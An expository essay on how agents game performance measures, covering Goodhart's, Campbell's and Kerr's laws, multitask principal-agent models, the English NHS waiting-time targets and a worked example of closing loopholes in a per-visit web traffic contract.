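# Gaming Metrics in Principal-Agent Relationships: Loopholes, Spam Traffic, Teacher Incentives and the Design of Rewards

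## What it means to game a measure

Gaming a metric means improving a measured result in ways that do not serve the purpose of the measurement. Economists and scholars of management and public administration have written about it because it occurs wherever one party pays another according to a number, such as website visits, test scores, hospital waiting times or tonnes of nails. The people who do it are not always dishonest, and often they break no rule.

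A shop that wants customers for its website might pay a supplier two cents per visitor. The supplier discovers that the cheapest visitors to attract are people with no interest in the shop, who load the page, leave within seconds and buy nothing. It then bills the shop for these visits, all of which were real.

Another example is a school authority that gives teachers a bonus when their pupils' test scores rise. One teacher uses past papers to work out which questions will probably come up, then spends the spring drilling them. Scores rise. The pupils presumably remember some of what they practised, but they may know hardly more mathematics than they would have without the drilling.

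The shop and the school authority are *principals*, who pay someone else to do what they want done. The supplier and the teacher are the *agents* they pay, whose actions the principals cannot fully observe. The *measure* is the recorded quantity that sets the pay, here visits or scores. The *goal* is what the principal wants, here customers or educated children, and the measure only approximates it. *Gaming* is raising the measure in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not the agent breaks a rule. A *loophole* is an action that harms the principal but breaks no term of the contract, such as sending the shop bored visitors when the contract specified only visits. *Fabrication* is falsifying the record itself, for example by simulating visits with software or correcting answer sheets after the test.

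### Why pay on a measure at all

Principals pay on measures because they cannot see the work. In the standard model, which Holmström (2016) describes in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the agent chooses a level of effort and the principal sees only a result that mixes effort with luck. In the simplest version, x = e + ε, where x is the result, e is the effort and ε is everything outside the agent's control. The principal would like to pay for e but has to pay for x, even though a bad month could mean bad weather rather than idleness.

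Holmström ran into the problem before he was an economist. At 23 he toured the factories of Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, collecting data for a planning model that would help headquarters divide its investment money. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers to give him so that their plans would get funded. He recommended that the company drop the project.

Often the principal cannot observe the goal either. *Holding Accountability to Account* (Rothstein, 2008), a review of performance incentives for an education conference, gives several examples. Some goals cost too much to observe. In 1970 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American testing programme, sent trained evaluators to watch teenagers work out recommendations in groups, to see whether they could apply democratic procedures. The programme dropped the exercise when its budget shrank. Other goals take years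 to show. Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon wrote in 1938 that the final appraisal of a school system lay in its effect on the community, in things like delinquency and voter registration. And some goals can hardly be measured. The political scientist James Q. Wilson joked that bureau chiefs at the US State Department would end up on welfare if their pay depended on proving that they had met their objectives. Rothstein notes that paying diplomats per dinner might well produce more dinners while the national interest was neglected.

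The realistic alternative to a flawed measure is often no measure, which has its own drawbacks. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, studied what happened when the government set hospitals a few key targets and put chief executives' jobs at risk. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood also found signs of gaming around this target, so nobody can say exactly how much of the drop was real. They still doubt that anyone would want to return to the earlier waiting times.

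### The forms gaming takes

The simplest form of gaming is shifting effort towards what is measured. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and Bevan and Hood cite an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. It is less clear that every such shift is gaming. Rothstein points out that incentives are supposed to redirect attention, and a teacher who drops art for arithmetic may be doing what the authority asked. It becomes gaming when the authority also wanted the art but had no way to reward it.

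Agents can also reclassify cases without changing the work itself. According to Campbell (1979) in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, President Nixon's crackdown on crime mainly changed the crime statistics, because police failed to record some offences and filed others under less serious headings. Rothstein describes schools that move pupils into or out of special education, depending on where their scores will do the least damage.

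Agents can also game a measure through timing. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes an insurance company where a clerk who was absent or late three times within six months lost that year's entire raise. The company counted each absence once, however many days it lasted. A clerk on a second absence therefore had good reason to stay home until the first was more than six months old. Agents sometimes hold down current results to avoid higher targets later. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory director exceeded the plan only slightly. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this the ratchet effect.

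Agents can also game a measure by choosing whom to serve. Campbell reports that when employment offices rated their staff by the number of people placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. This practice is known as creaming. Finally, an agent can make up the results. Holmström gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

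Bevan and Hood observe that when a target appears to have been met, there are four possibilities, which can look the same to the principal. All may be well, or the agent may have neglected unmeasured work, hit the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed the target and hidden the fact.

### Where a loophole ends and fraud begins

A rough way to tell a loophole from falsification is to check whether every line of the record is true. In a well-known story, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) retells the story with a "supposedly", and it may well be legend, but it illustrates a loophole because every cobra handed in was a real dead cobra. Altering a pupil's answer sheet is falsification because it makes the record untrue. *Changing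 Incentives Creates Security Risks* (Schneier, 2011) points out that teachers in Washington, DC, had always been able to do this, but had little reason to until the school system offered $8,000 bonuses and threatened to fire teachers whose pupils did badly.

Practitioners draw the line between gaming and lying in about the same place. In the early 1990s the British government judged health authorities by how much approved activity they bought per pound. In an interview for Mathieson's *Take aim at NHS targets*, the economist John Appleby remembers "perverse incentives, gaming and straight lying". In his terms, authorities that bought more of whichever operation most improved the ratio were gaming, which was different from lying.

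The test is harder to apply when the contract is loosely worded. The government wanted every patient to be offered a doctor's appointment within two working days. Many practices responded by refusing to book anything further ahead, and 30% of patients in one survey said they could not make an appointment three or more working days in advance. Nothing in the record was false. Rothstein also describes schools that suspend weak pupils for "real or alleged infractions" so that they miss the exam. A school that does this for a real infraction has used a loophole, but inventing the infraction means falsifying a record, though not the record that determines pay.

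A school experiment in Texarkana, in the American South, shows why people disagree about what counts as gaming a measure. The experiment paid private contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores. Campbell writes that the contractors had been teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. They defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it.

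This defence is better than it first looks, because the principal chose the terms, and an agent who must also satisfy the principal's unwritten wishes can never know when the job is done. But everyone involved knew what the scores were supposed to stand for, and a test no longer measures what pupils know if they have learned its answers in advance. Most people thought this was a scandal. Yet when Campbell wrote, people were still debating whether a contractor could tutor pupils on *similar* items from other tests, which is close to what the teacher with the past papers does. No contract lists everything its author wants, so some actions will always meet its terms without doing what the author wanted, and "I did what it said" will be a fair answer to only some complaints.

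### Kerr, Campbell and Goodhart

Three writers of the 1970s usually get the credit for all this, and people quote them almost interchangeably. They made different claims.

In an article first published in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr argued that people find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Many organisations nonetheless reward the behaviour they want to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. Kerr offered four causes: managers like simple numerical standards, visible work crowds out invisible work, concern for fairness sometimes outranks efficiency, and some people who set rewards are hypocrites who are getting what they want.

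Kerr's evidence consists of examples that vary in quality. In Broward County, Florida, a psychiatrist earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the same person competent. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. We can't tell how many of those verdicts were due to the fee, because the people who reach such a hearing are not a random sample and there is no county that paid a flat fee for comparison. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, dispute Kerr's idea of folly, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and that a reward that looks inconsistent can be a sensible way to do so.

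Donald Campbell, a methodologist of social research, argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; journal version 1979) that the more an indicator matters for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws. His account of American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes solved illustrates both. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed, which made the statistic false and the sentences unjust.

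Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", but one of his comparisons is suggestive. Chicago took elaborate precautions with its vote counts and very few with its census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote counts. He argued that this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently.

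Goodhart's law originated in central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to guide policy, and each country chose the monetary aggregate (a particular way of adding up cash and deposits) that had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the chosen aggregate did especially badly. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it "for control purposes". In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He adds that authorities like to see their targets met and may ignore manipulation by the people they regulate, a point usually lost when the law is reduced to a slogan. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes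 a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's restatement from 1997.

In the case of the teacher with the bonus, Kerr would say that the authority wanted learning, paid for scores, and got scores. Goodhart would say that scores now predict learning less well than they did. Campbell would expect both doctored answer sheets and worse lessons. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, by alexwlchan, quotes Cat Hicks, who thinks that people who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. She is probably right where gaming is concerned, since Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats.

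### When a measure fails and nobody is exploiting it

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. His running example is height as a measure of basketball ability.

*Regressional* failure comes from chance. If the measure equals the goal plus noise, whoever scores highest has probably been lucky as well as good. Suppose luck accounts for half of the variance in class scores, and both luck and learning follow a bell curve. A class that scores ten points above the average has then, on average, learned only five points' worth more. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is 6′3″. *Extremal* failure happens far outside the usual range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. *Causal* failure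 happens when someone raises a measure that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, as when someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball. *Adversarial* failure happens when another person with different aims manipulates the measure, as when an aspiring professional player lies about his height.

Gaming by an agent belongs under the adversarial heading, which Manheim and Garrabrant later divided in two. In the first kind, where they place Campbell's law, the agent already has his own purposes and exploits a measure that the principal was going to use anyway. In the second, which they name after the cobras, the principal's reward creates the motive. The website supplier and the teacher on a bonus are both examples of the second kind. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories do not match the original laws, which nobody had stated formally.

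The classification matters because the remedies differ. If the only problem is noise, Garrabrant argues, the principal should still pick the highest scorer but expect less than the score indicates. The principal can use a second measure with independent errors to estimate how much less. Against an adversary, he suggests little beyond keeping the measure secret, and he admits that theory provides very little help. The kinds can also occur together, since an agent can exploit existing noise or extreme cases. But if last year's best class falls back towards the average, that alone is not evidence against the teacher.

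## Deciding how much pay should depend on the measure

A principal who expects an agent to game a measure still has to decide how much the agent's pay should depend on it. The *incentive strength* is how much the agent's pay changes when the measure changes by one unit. It is two cents for a website supplier paid two cents per visit, and zero for a teacher on a flat salary.

Economists long treated the question of how much pay should depend on a measure as mainly about risk. If results depend partly on luck, a cautious agent wants extra money for accepting uncertain pay, so the principal should tie less of the pay to a noisy measure. That reasoning could not explain why so many people whose output is easy to count earn a fixed wage. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proposed that this happens because most jobs contain several tasks, and paying for one of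 them draws effort away from the rest.

### When the principal cannot measure an important task

In the model, the agent divides effort among several tasks. Effort is a burden to the agent and benefits the principal, who sees only a noisy measure of some of the tasks. Pay is linear, meaning a fixed sum plus a constant rate for each unit of each measure. The agent adds effort to a task until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra burden. If work on one task makes work on another more tiring, raising the rate for the first reduces effort on the second.

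Their main example is a teacher who can teach basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The best incentive strength for the test is

b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the school authority of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which one task gets harder as the teacher does more of the other. In the denominator, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the test.

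The top line contains the new idea. If the two tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the authority should pay what basic skills are worth, less a discount for risk. If they compete for the teacher's energy, the authority should also subtract the value of the thinking that goes untaught. The best rate can then be zero even when the test is perfectly reliable. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. Disagreements about test bonuses are therefore partly about the factual question of whether drilling arithmetic leaves a teacher with more or less capacity for everything else.

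Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and without care the job is worth nothing to her. They assume that the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. On a fixed fee, the homeowner can ask him to divide those hours sensibly. If she adds a bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his attention into speed, because any hour he spends on care reduces his bonus. If she penalises speed, he puts no effort into it and works fewer hours. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

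This is an extreme case. The smallest bonus ruins the job because the builder was indifferent, and a builder with some pride in his work would presumably need a larger bonus before he did the job badly. The result also depends on the agent doing something useful for a fixed fee. Most salaried teachers do teach, but a website supplier who is paid the same regardless of traffic may send no visitors. The case for fixed pay is therefore much stronger for employees than for distant suppliers.

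Holmstrom and Milgrom point to several patterns that fit their account. Contracts often reward timely completion for commercial buildings but rarely for home renovations, and commercial buyers are better at specifying and checking quality. In American fast food, franchisees paid the parent company at most 10% of sales as a royalty and kept the rest, whereas managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive. A franchisee who lets the restaurant decline loses part of his own investment, so the parent company can let him profit from today's sales with little risk that he will neglect the restaurant. These are observations about existing contracts, so other explanations are possible. Home renovation plans change constantly, for example, which would make a deadline hard to enforce anyway.

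### Splitting jobs and banning competing work

Pay is only one way to direct effort. A principal can also reduce what the agent gains from doing something else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider employees who can spend office hours on private business. They assume that the employer can ban an activity outright but can't ration it, since a rule against personal phone calls is easier to enforce than one limiting them to 2% of the day. An employee on a high commission already loses money when she makes personal calls, so the employer can allow them. An employee on a fixed wage loses no pay and will make too many, so a ban makes more sense. The employer should therefore impose more rules when incentive pay is weaker. On this view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy may be a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure, though people usually take them as a sign of bad management.

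Whether an activity is worth banning depends on how much excess time it attracts, so the best rules can forbid a more valuable pastime and permit a less valuable one. Bans could also work against gaming. A shop might forbid its supplier to buy visits from pop-up windows, for example, but the ban helps only if the shop can tell when the supplier breaks it.

The other remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine two identical workers and many small tasks. They find that the employer should give each task to only one worker, because sharing a task exposes both workers' pay to the same bad luck. One worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives and a heavier workload, and the other should get the hardest to measure, with weak incentives. Strong incentives are safe for the first worker because she has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. In a school,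 one teacher might earn a bonus for teaching basic skills while a colleague on a fixed salary teaches pupils to reason and write.

They admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can split tasks between workers. A factory can't make one worker responsible for speed and another for care when the same object requires both. The model also leaves out tasks that are easier to do together. Even when the split is possible, it protects only the unmeasured tasks, so the basic-skills teacher can still drill last year's exam questions.

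### Working out the incentive strength

Some actions raise the measure but are worth nothing to the principal. The economist George Baker wrote about this problem in 1992, and his *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes measures by how much they distort effort and how much risk they impose. Budde's *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006) gives a version simple enough to work out by hand.

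The agent chooses an amount of each action, listed as a = (a₁, a₂, …). The list f gives the value to the principal of one unit of each action, so output is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …. The list g gives how much one unit of each action raises the measure, so the measure is g·a. Effort costs the agent ½|a|², half the sum of the squared amounts, so each extra unit of an action costs more than the one before. Pay is s + b(g·a), where s is a fixed sum and b is the incentive strength.

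The agent picks the actions that maximise pay minus cost, s + b(g·a) − ½|a|², which gives a = bg. The agent therefore does more of whatever moves the measure most, regardless of what the principal values.

Next, put those actions into the total surplus, which is output minus the cost of effort. The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money between the two parties, leaving

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

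This rises with b at first and then falls. It is highest at

b* = (f·g)/(g·g)

where it equals ½(f·g)²/(g·g). A principal who could simply dictate the agent's actions would choose a = f and get a surplus of ½(f·f). Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the attainable surplus that the best contract captures:

(f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g when they are drawn as arrows. The share quantifies the measure's *alignment*, meaning how closely the actions that raise the measure match the actions that serve the goal. If the arrows point the same way, the share is 1. If they are at right angles, it is 0, and the principal should not base pay on the measure. Baker had proposed the cosine, and Budde squared it to make it equal the share of surplus.

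Suppose the supplier from the first example can find interested readers or send junk visits. Only readers are worth anything to the shop, so f = (1, 0). A unit of effort spent on junk produces twice as many visits, so g = (1, 2). Then f·g = 1 and g·g = 5, and the best incentive strength is 0.2. A better measure, such as a count of visits longer than a minute, could have g = (1, 0.5).

| Contract | Effort on readers | Effort on junk | Output | Cost of effort | Surplus |
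|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop dictates the work | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All visits, b = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All visits, b = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Better measure, b = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Better measure, b = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

If a shop pays 1 per visit because a reader is worth 1 to it, it gets its readers. But the supplier also spends so much on junk traffic that together they are worse off by 1.5 than with no deal. If there is no fixed payment in either direction, the shop pays 5 for visitors worth 1, and the supplier profits.

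Even under the best contract on the crude measure, the shop pays for a lot of junk, since the supplier puts twice as much effort into junk as into readers. The shop tolerates this because cutting the rate further would lose readers as well. Switching to the better measure quadruples the surplus, from 0.1 to 0.4. The amount of junk stays the same, and the gain comes from the shop being able to pay four times as much per unit. The better measure also makes mistakes in setting the rate less harmful, so setting b at 1, which is very harmful with the crude measure, becomes a minor error.

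The shop doesn't know f or g, but it may not need to. Because a = bg, output divided by the measure equals (f·g)/(g·g), which is b*. So the shop should pay what an average visit is worth, averaged over the visits that the payment attracts. If it values visits based on the customers it had before it hired the supplier, it will pay far too much. At b* with no fixed payment, the shop pays the supplier everything it gains, so unless it can charge the supplier an upfront fee, it earns more by paying half that rate.

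If the agent dislikes risk and the measure contains noise, b* falls to (f·g)/(g·g + rσ²), with r and σ² as before. The share of surplus becomes cos²θ × 1/(1 + rσ²/(g·g)), so distortion and risk each reduce it separately. This matters when the better-aligned measure is also the noisier one. The shop could pay on sales, which junk visits don't affect, but sales depend on the weather and on the shop's own prices. In the example, paying on sales gives a surplus of 0.5/(1 + rσ²), against 0.1 for an exact count of visits, so sales are the better measure unless rσ² is above 4. A large supplier with hundreds of clients can probably absorb that kind of risk, while a teacher with one class and a mortgage can't.

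All this assumes that the two activities don't interfere with each other. Suppose instead that the supplier has a small staff, so each unit of junk raises the cost of finding the next reader by half a unit, and vice versa. With the crude measure, the supplier then finds no readers at any price, and the best incentive strength is zero, as Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded. Budde shows that the angle between f and g is misleading here, and that the principal should compare the actions the agent will take with those the principal would have chosen. This correction can raise or lower the estimated share of surplus. In Budde's own example, where the tasks help each other, the share is ¾ instead of the ½ that the simple formula gives.

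### A test: hospital waiting times

Both models favour weak incentives when the measure is poor. Holmström went further in his Nobel lecture, advising that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives for their own staff and sometimes use no performance pay at all. The English health service instead gave hospital managers strong incentives to meet waiting-time limits, though it did not pay them a rate per unit. From 2000 the government told hospitals that no patient should wait more than 18 months for a planned admission, then cut the limit in stages to six months by the end of 2005. Managers' jobs depended on key targets that included these limits, and managers who met them got more freedom and could keep some of their surpluses.

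Bevan and Hood report many cases of gaming besides those in Bristol eye clinics. Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target, and one graph shows a spike in calls at almost exactly eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Across the studies they collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. No one audited the figures systematically, so the true share could be higher.

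Yet waits really did get shorter. The UK had just given its separate nations control of health care, and Scotland chose not to adopt the English regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared changes in the two countries before and after 2000, which removes any trend they had in common. They estimate that the policy cut the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20%, and the number waiting a year or more by about 60%. They could not tell from their data whether other care had suffered.

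To find out, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, 2008) used the records of admitted patients. These give the time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself, which a hospital could not shorten just by suspending the patient from the waiting list. Compared with Scotland, the average wait fell by 13 days, and the 90th-percentile wait, which nine in ten patients stay below, fell by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11%. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays did not change detectably, and deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland.

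The same researchers did find signs of gaming. Where the share of patients about to exceed the limit was one percentage point higher, a hospital admitted nearly 1% more patients in the next quarter, suspended about 2% more from its list and removed at least 2.5% more. Propper and colleagues think this was probably either better upkeep of the list or too small to matter. But their measures of quality cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so the results would not include anyone who needed an operation but was quietly dropped.

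*Space, place and (waiting) time*, an article on health policy, gives a less favourable account of the episode. It says that research found little increase in overall hospital activity, and that hospitals met the targets by treating the longest waiters ahead of more urgent cases. Part of the disagreement arises because the 11% rise is relative to Scotland, where admissions fell, while English admissions mostly levelled off before rising towards the end. The share of urgent cases admitted within two weeks fell gradually in England, but the two countries had started to diverge before the targets, so Propper and colleagues could not say whether the policy was responsible.

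On balance, the strong targets seem to have done more good than harm. Davies, in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, a comment for the Institute for Government, also says there is good evidence that the four-hour emergency target substantially reduced deaths. This doesn't contradict the theory, because long waits were a large part of what patients wanted the government to fix, so the measure was much closer to the goal than a count of website visits is. In Baker's model, any incentive less than twice as strong as the best one is also better than none. The comparison with Scotland shows that a strong incentive beat a weak one, but not whether a slightly weaker incentive would have kept most of the gains with less manipulation of waiting lists.

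Propper and colleagues suggest that other circumstances helped: staff agreed that the waits were a disgrace, hospitals could plan because the government announced the falling limits years ahead, and the health service was getting a lot of new money. A principal without these advantages should expect smaller gains. The gains also did not last. In 2016 the government removed financial penalties for missing the waiting-time targets, according to *Outsourcing National Health Service Surgery to the Private Sector*. The Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reports that the service was missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets. A pandemic came in between, so the removal of penalties is probably not the only cause.

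### Choosing agents who lean the other way

The doctors may also have kept the targets from doing more damage, since they still made many of the decisions about individual patients and most of them presumably care more about the sickest patients than about a waiting-time limit. Nobody has tested this. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) formally work out a similar remedy, in which the principal hires someone who cares too much about whatever the principal measures badly, then ties that person's pay strongly to what the principal measures well.

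In one model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two aims, such as profit and the environment. She knows better than the firm where the money would do most good, so the firm uses bonuses to get her to act on what she knows. Because environmental benefit is harder to measure than profit, a large environmental bonus would mostly encourage her to game the environmental figures. The firm therefore bases her bonus mainly on profit, which leads her to put too much of the budget towards it. A manager with a personal bias towards the environment corrects for this.

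The required bias has a simple formula when both aims and both measures are equally variable. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between measured and real performance for profit and for the environment. Let c be how much the manager minds departing from her preferred split of the budget, and k how much the firm minds departing from its own. Then the ideal manager's preferred share for profit differs from the firm's by (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(3c + k).

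Suppose the firm wants a half-and-half split, ρ₁ is 0.9, ρ₂ is 0.3, and c and k are both 1. The firm should hire someone who would spend only 35% on profit if left to herself. Her bonuses bring her back to 50% on average, whereas a manager who shared the firm's views would end up at 60%. Choosing the biased manager adds only about 4% to the gain the firm already gets from performance pay.

The remedy suits only some situations. If the manager knows nothing that the firm doesn't, or if both measures are perfect or both are worthless, the firm should hire someone who agrees with it. A biased manager also expects more money for making choices she dislikes. But the remedy is useful where the firm can't split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom would separate measured from unmeasured work, which is impossible when the job is a single decision about where the money goes.

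Chaigneau and Sahuguet use their result to defend companies that talk about the environment but pay their chief executives almost entirely on financial results. This arrangement, which critics call window dressing, could be sensible if the chief executive is a committed environmentalist. But Kerr's hypocrites would write exactly the same contract, so an outsider would have to look at whom the company hired to tell whether it is window dressing.

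Chaigneau and Sahuguet similarly suggest that hospitals could hire doctors who like to take time over individual cases and give advice, and then pay them based on short-term results. But the pay scheme affects who applies. A bonus for operations most attracts doctors who already like operating, the opposite of what the hospital needs. Chaigneau and Sahuguet acknowledge this problem and suggest that hospitals screen applicants for credible signs of their values, such as having given time or money to charity as medical students.

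## Looking for loopholes before the contract is signed

The formulas for incentive strength start from a list of things the agent might do. It is best to draw up that list before signing, while the principal can still change the terms. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends an exercise he calls "pre-gaming". The principal imagines how people would game a proposed measure, then changes the measure or the reward to stop them. This resembles a pre-mortem, where a team supposes its project has already failed and works out why.

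Manheim warns that people often run such exercises badly, and he gives no script for this one. But a principal can turn his advice into a short routine:

1. Write down the goal without mentioning the measure. The shop should write "customers", for example, and not "more visits". If the people commissioning the work can't agree on a goal, they should settle that before going further, since Manheim thinks a measure built on incompatible goals is often worse than nothing.
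2. Trace how the measure is produced, listing everything that happens between the agent's work and the number on the bill.
3. At each step, ask how someone who cared nothing for the goal could raise the count most cheaply.
4. For each answer, change the measure, add a condition to the contract, or accept the loss.

Manheim adds some cautions about the last step. A condition shouldn't dictate how the agent works. If a school pays teachers for hours in the classroom, they will spend less time planning lessons and consulting colleagues. The school could also require set amounts of planning and consulting, but then teachers could no longer choose the activity that would most help their pupils. Adding a second measure doesn't help much if the same trick raises both, so testing more subjects does nothing to prevent cheating on tests. A measure that is too easily gamed to determine pay may still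 be useful as feedback.

### A one-sentence contract

Suppose a shop's whole contract with a traffic supplier reads "We pay $0.05 per visitor." The contract doesn't mention how visitors are counted. Something requests a page from the shop's website, a program logs the request and decides whether it came from a new visitor, and someone adds up the month's visitors and sends a bill. The easiest trick is at the last step, where the supplier can write a bigger number on the bill.

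That would be fabrication, and the shop could refuse to pay if it found out. Most of the other tricks are loopholes. The table adds one clause at a time.

| Clause added | What it stops | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own software does the counting | Billing for visitors who never came | Have one person reload the page a hundred times |
| Each visitor counts once in 30 days | Reloading | Run software that poses as a new visitor each time |
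| Automated visits don't count | Any software the shop can recognise | Open the page in pop-up windows, which people close at once |
| A visit must last 30 seconds | Most pop-ups | Pay people a little to leave the page open |
| The visitor must be in a country where the shop delivers | Paid visitors in countries with very low wages | Advertise a free phone that doesn't exist |
| The shop approves every advertisement | False promises | Advertise to people who are already searching for the shop by name |
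| The visitor must not have come in the past year | Billing for regular customers | Bill for new customers who were on their way anyway |
| The shop pays for at most 20,000 visitors a month | Losses above $1,000 a month | Any remaining trick, up to the limit |

The right-hand column will never be empty, but the shop only needs to make the tricks in it unprofitable. A supplier who cares only about money will send junk visits as long as they cost less than five cents each. Paying someone $2 an hour to sit through 30-second visits costs less than two cents a visit, so the supplier makes a profit. At $7 an hour, each visit costs nearly six cents, and the supplier loses money. The clauses about time and country therefore work much better together than separately, provided that the supplier can't fake a visitor's location. If the shop later raises its price to ten cents, the trick becomes profitable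 again, so the shop should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the price.

The clauses also have different drawbacks for the shop. Doing its own counting is very little trouble. The 30-second rule gives the supplier less reason to look for customers who find the phone number in ten seconds and call in an order, because it earns nothing for them. Approving every advertisement takes time and comes close to dictating the supplier's methods. The shop can enforce the ban on automated visits only when it can detect them.

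No condition will exclude customers who were coming anyway, because the log doesn't show what a visitor would have done without the advertisement. The shop can look for a different measure or accept the loss and pay less per visit. If a visit caused by the advertisement is worth five cents to the shop, and a quarter of the visitors would have come anyway, the average visit is worth 3.75 cents.

### Why competent principals leave loopholes

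Experienced principals sign contracts with loopholes that seem just as obvious. *Loopholes* (Jehiel and Newman, 2009) gives several examples, including Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that put counters on its typewriters and paid its stenographers by the keystroke. One typist was soon earning much more than the others by hitting the most convenient key as fast as she could with one hand while she ate lunch at her desk with the other. The company went back to fixed wages and close supervision.

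California required motorcyclists to "wear helmets", and riders strapped them to their arms. The state's vehicle code now requires the helmet to be on the person's head, fastened with its straps and sized to fit securely.

Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only when earnings rose from the year before. They shifted shipments between periods, booked expenses in the wrong period and put false dates on invoices. The false dates were fabrication, although Jehiel and Newman count the whole episode as a loophole. Heinz responded with expensive new accounting and supervision procedures, and changed who reported to whom.

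Jehiel and Newman argue that even a careful principal could write schemes like these, because a contract that deters cheating also hides the fact that cheating is possible. Someone who has only seen well-behaved agents can't tell whether they had no way to cheat or merely no reason to. If preventing cheating is expensive, a sensible principal may decide that the precautions are unnecessary and drop them.

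In their model, a project earns the principal R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the probability of success equals the agent's productive effort. The agent may also be able to cheat by putting effort into something that benefits only him, at α per unit of effort. His cost is half the square of his total effort, productive and cheating combined. The principal doesn't know whether cheating is possible, and the agent finds out only after signing the contract.

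Suppose she pays him w if the project succeeds. If he can't cheat, he chooses effort w and she earns w(R − w) on average, which is highest when w = R/2. If he can cheat and w is below α, he puts all his effort into cheating and she earns nothing. To prevent this she has to pay at least α, which leaves her with α(R − α). With R = 0.8 and α = 0.5, her choices are:

| Contract | Pay on success | Her profit if cheating is impossible | Her profit if cheating is possible |
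|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 |
| Tight | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

If p is her confidence that cheating is impossible, the loose contract earns 0.16p on average. It beats the tight one when p is above 0.15/0.16, or about 94%. She has to be that sure because the loose contract earns her only 0.01 more than the tight one if she is right, and 0.15 less if she is wrong.

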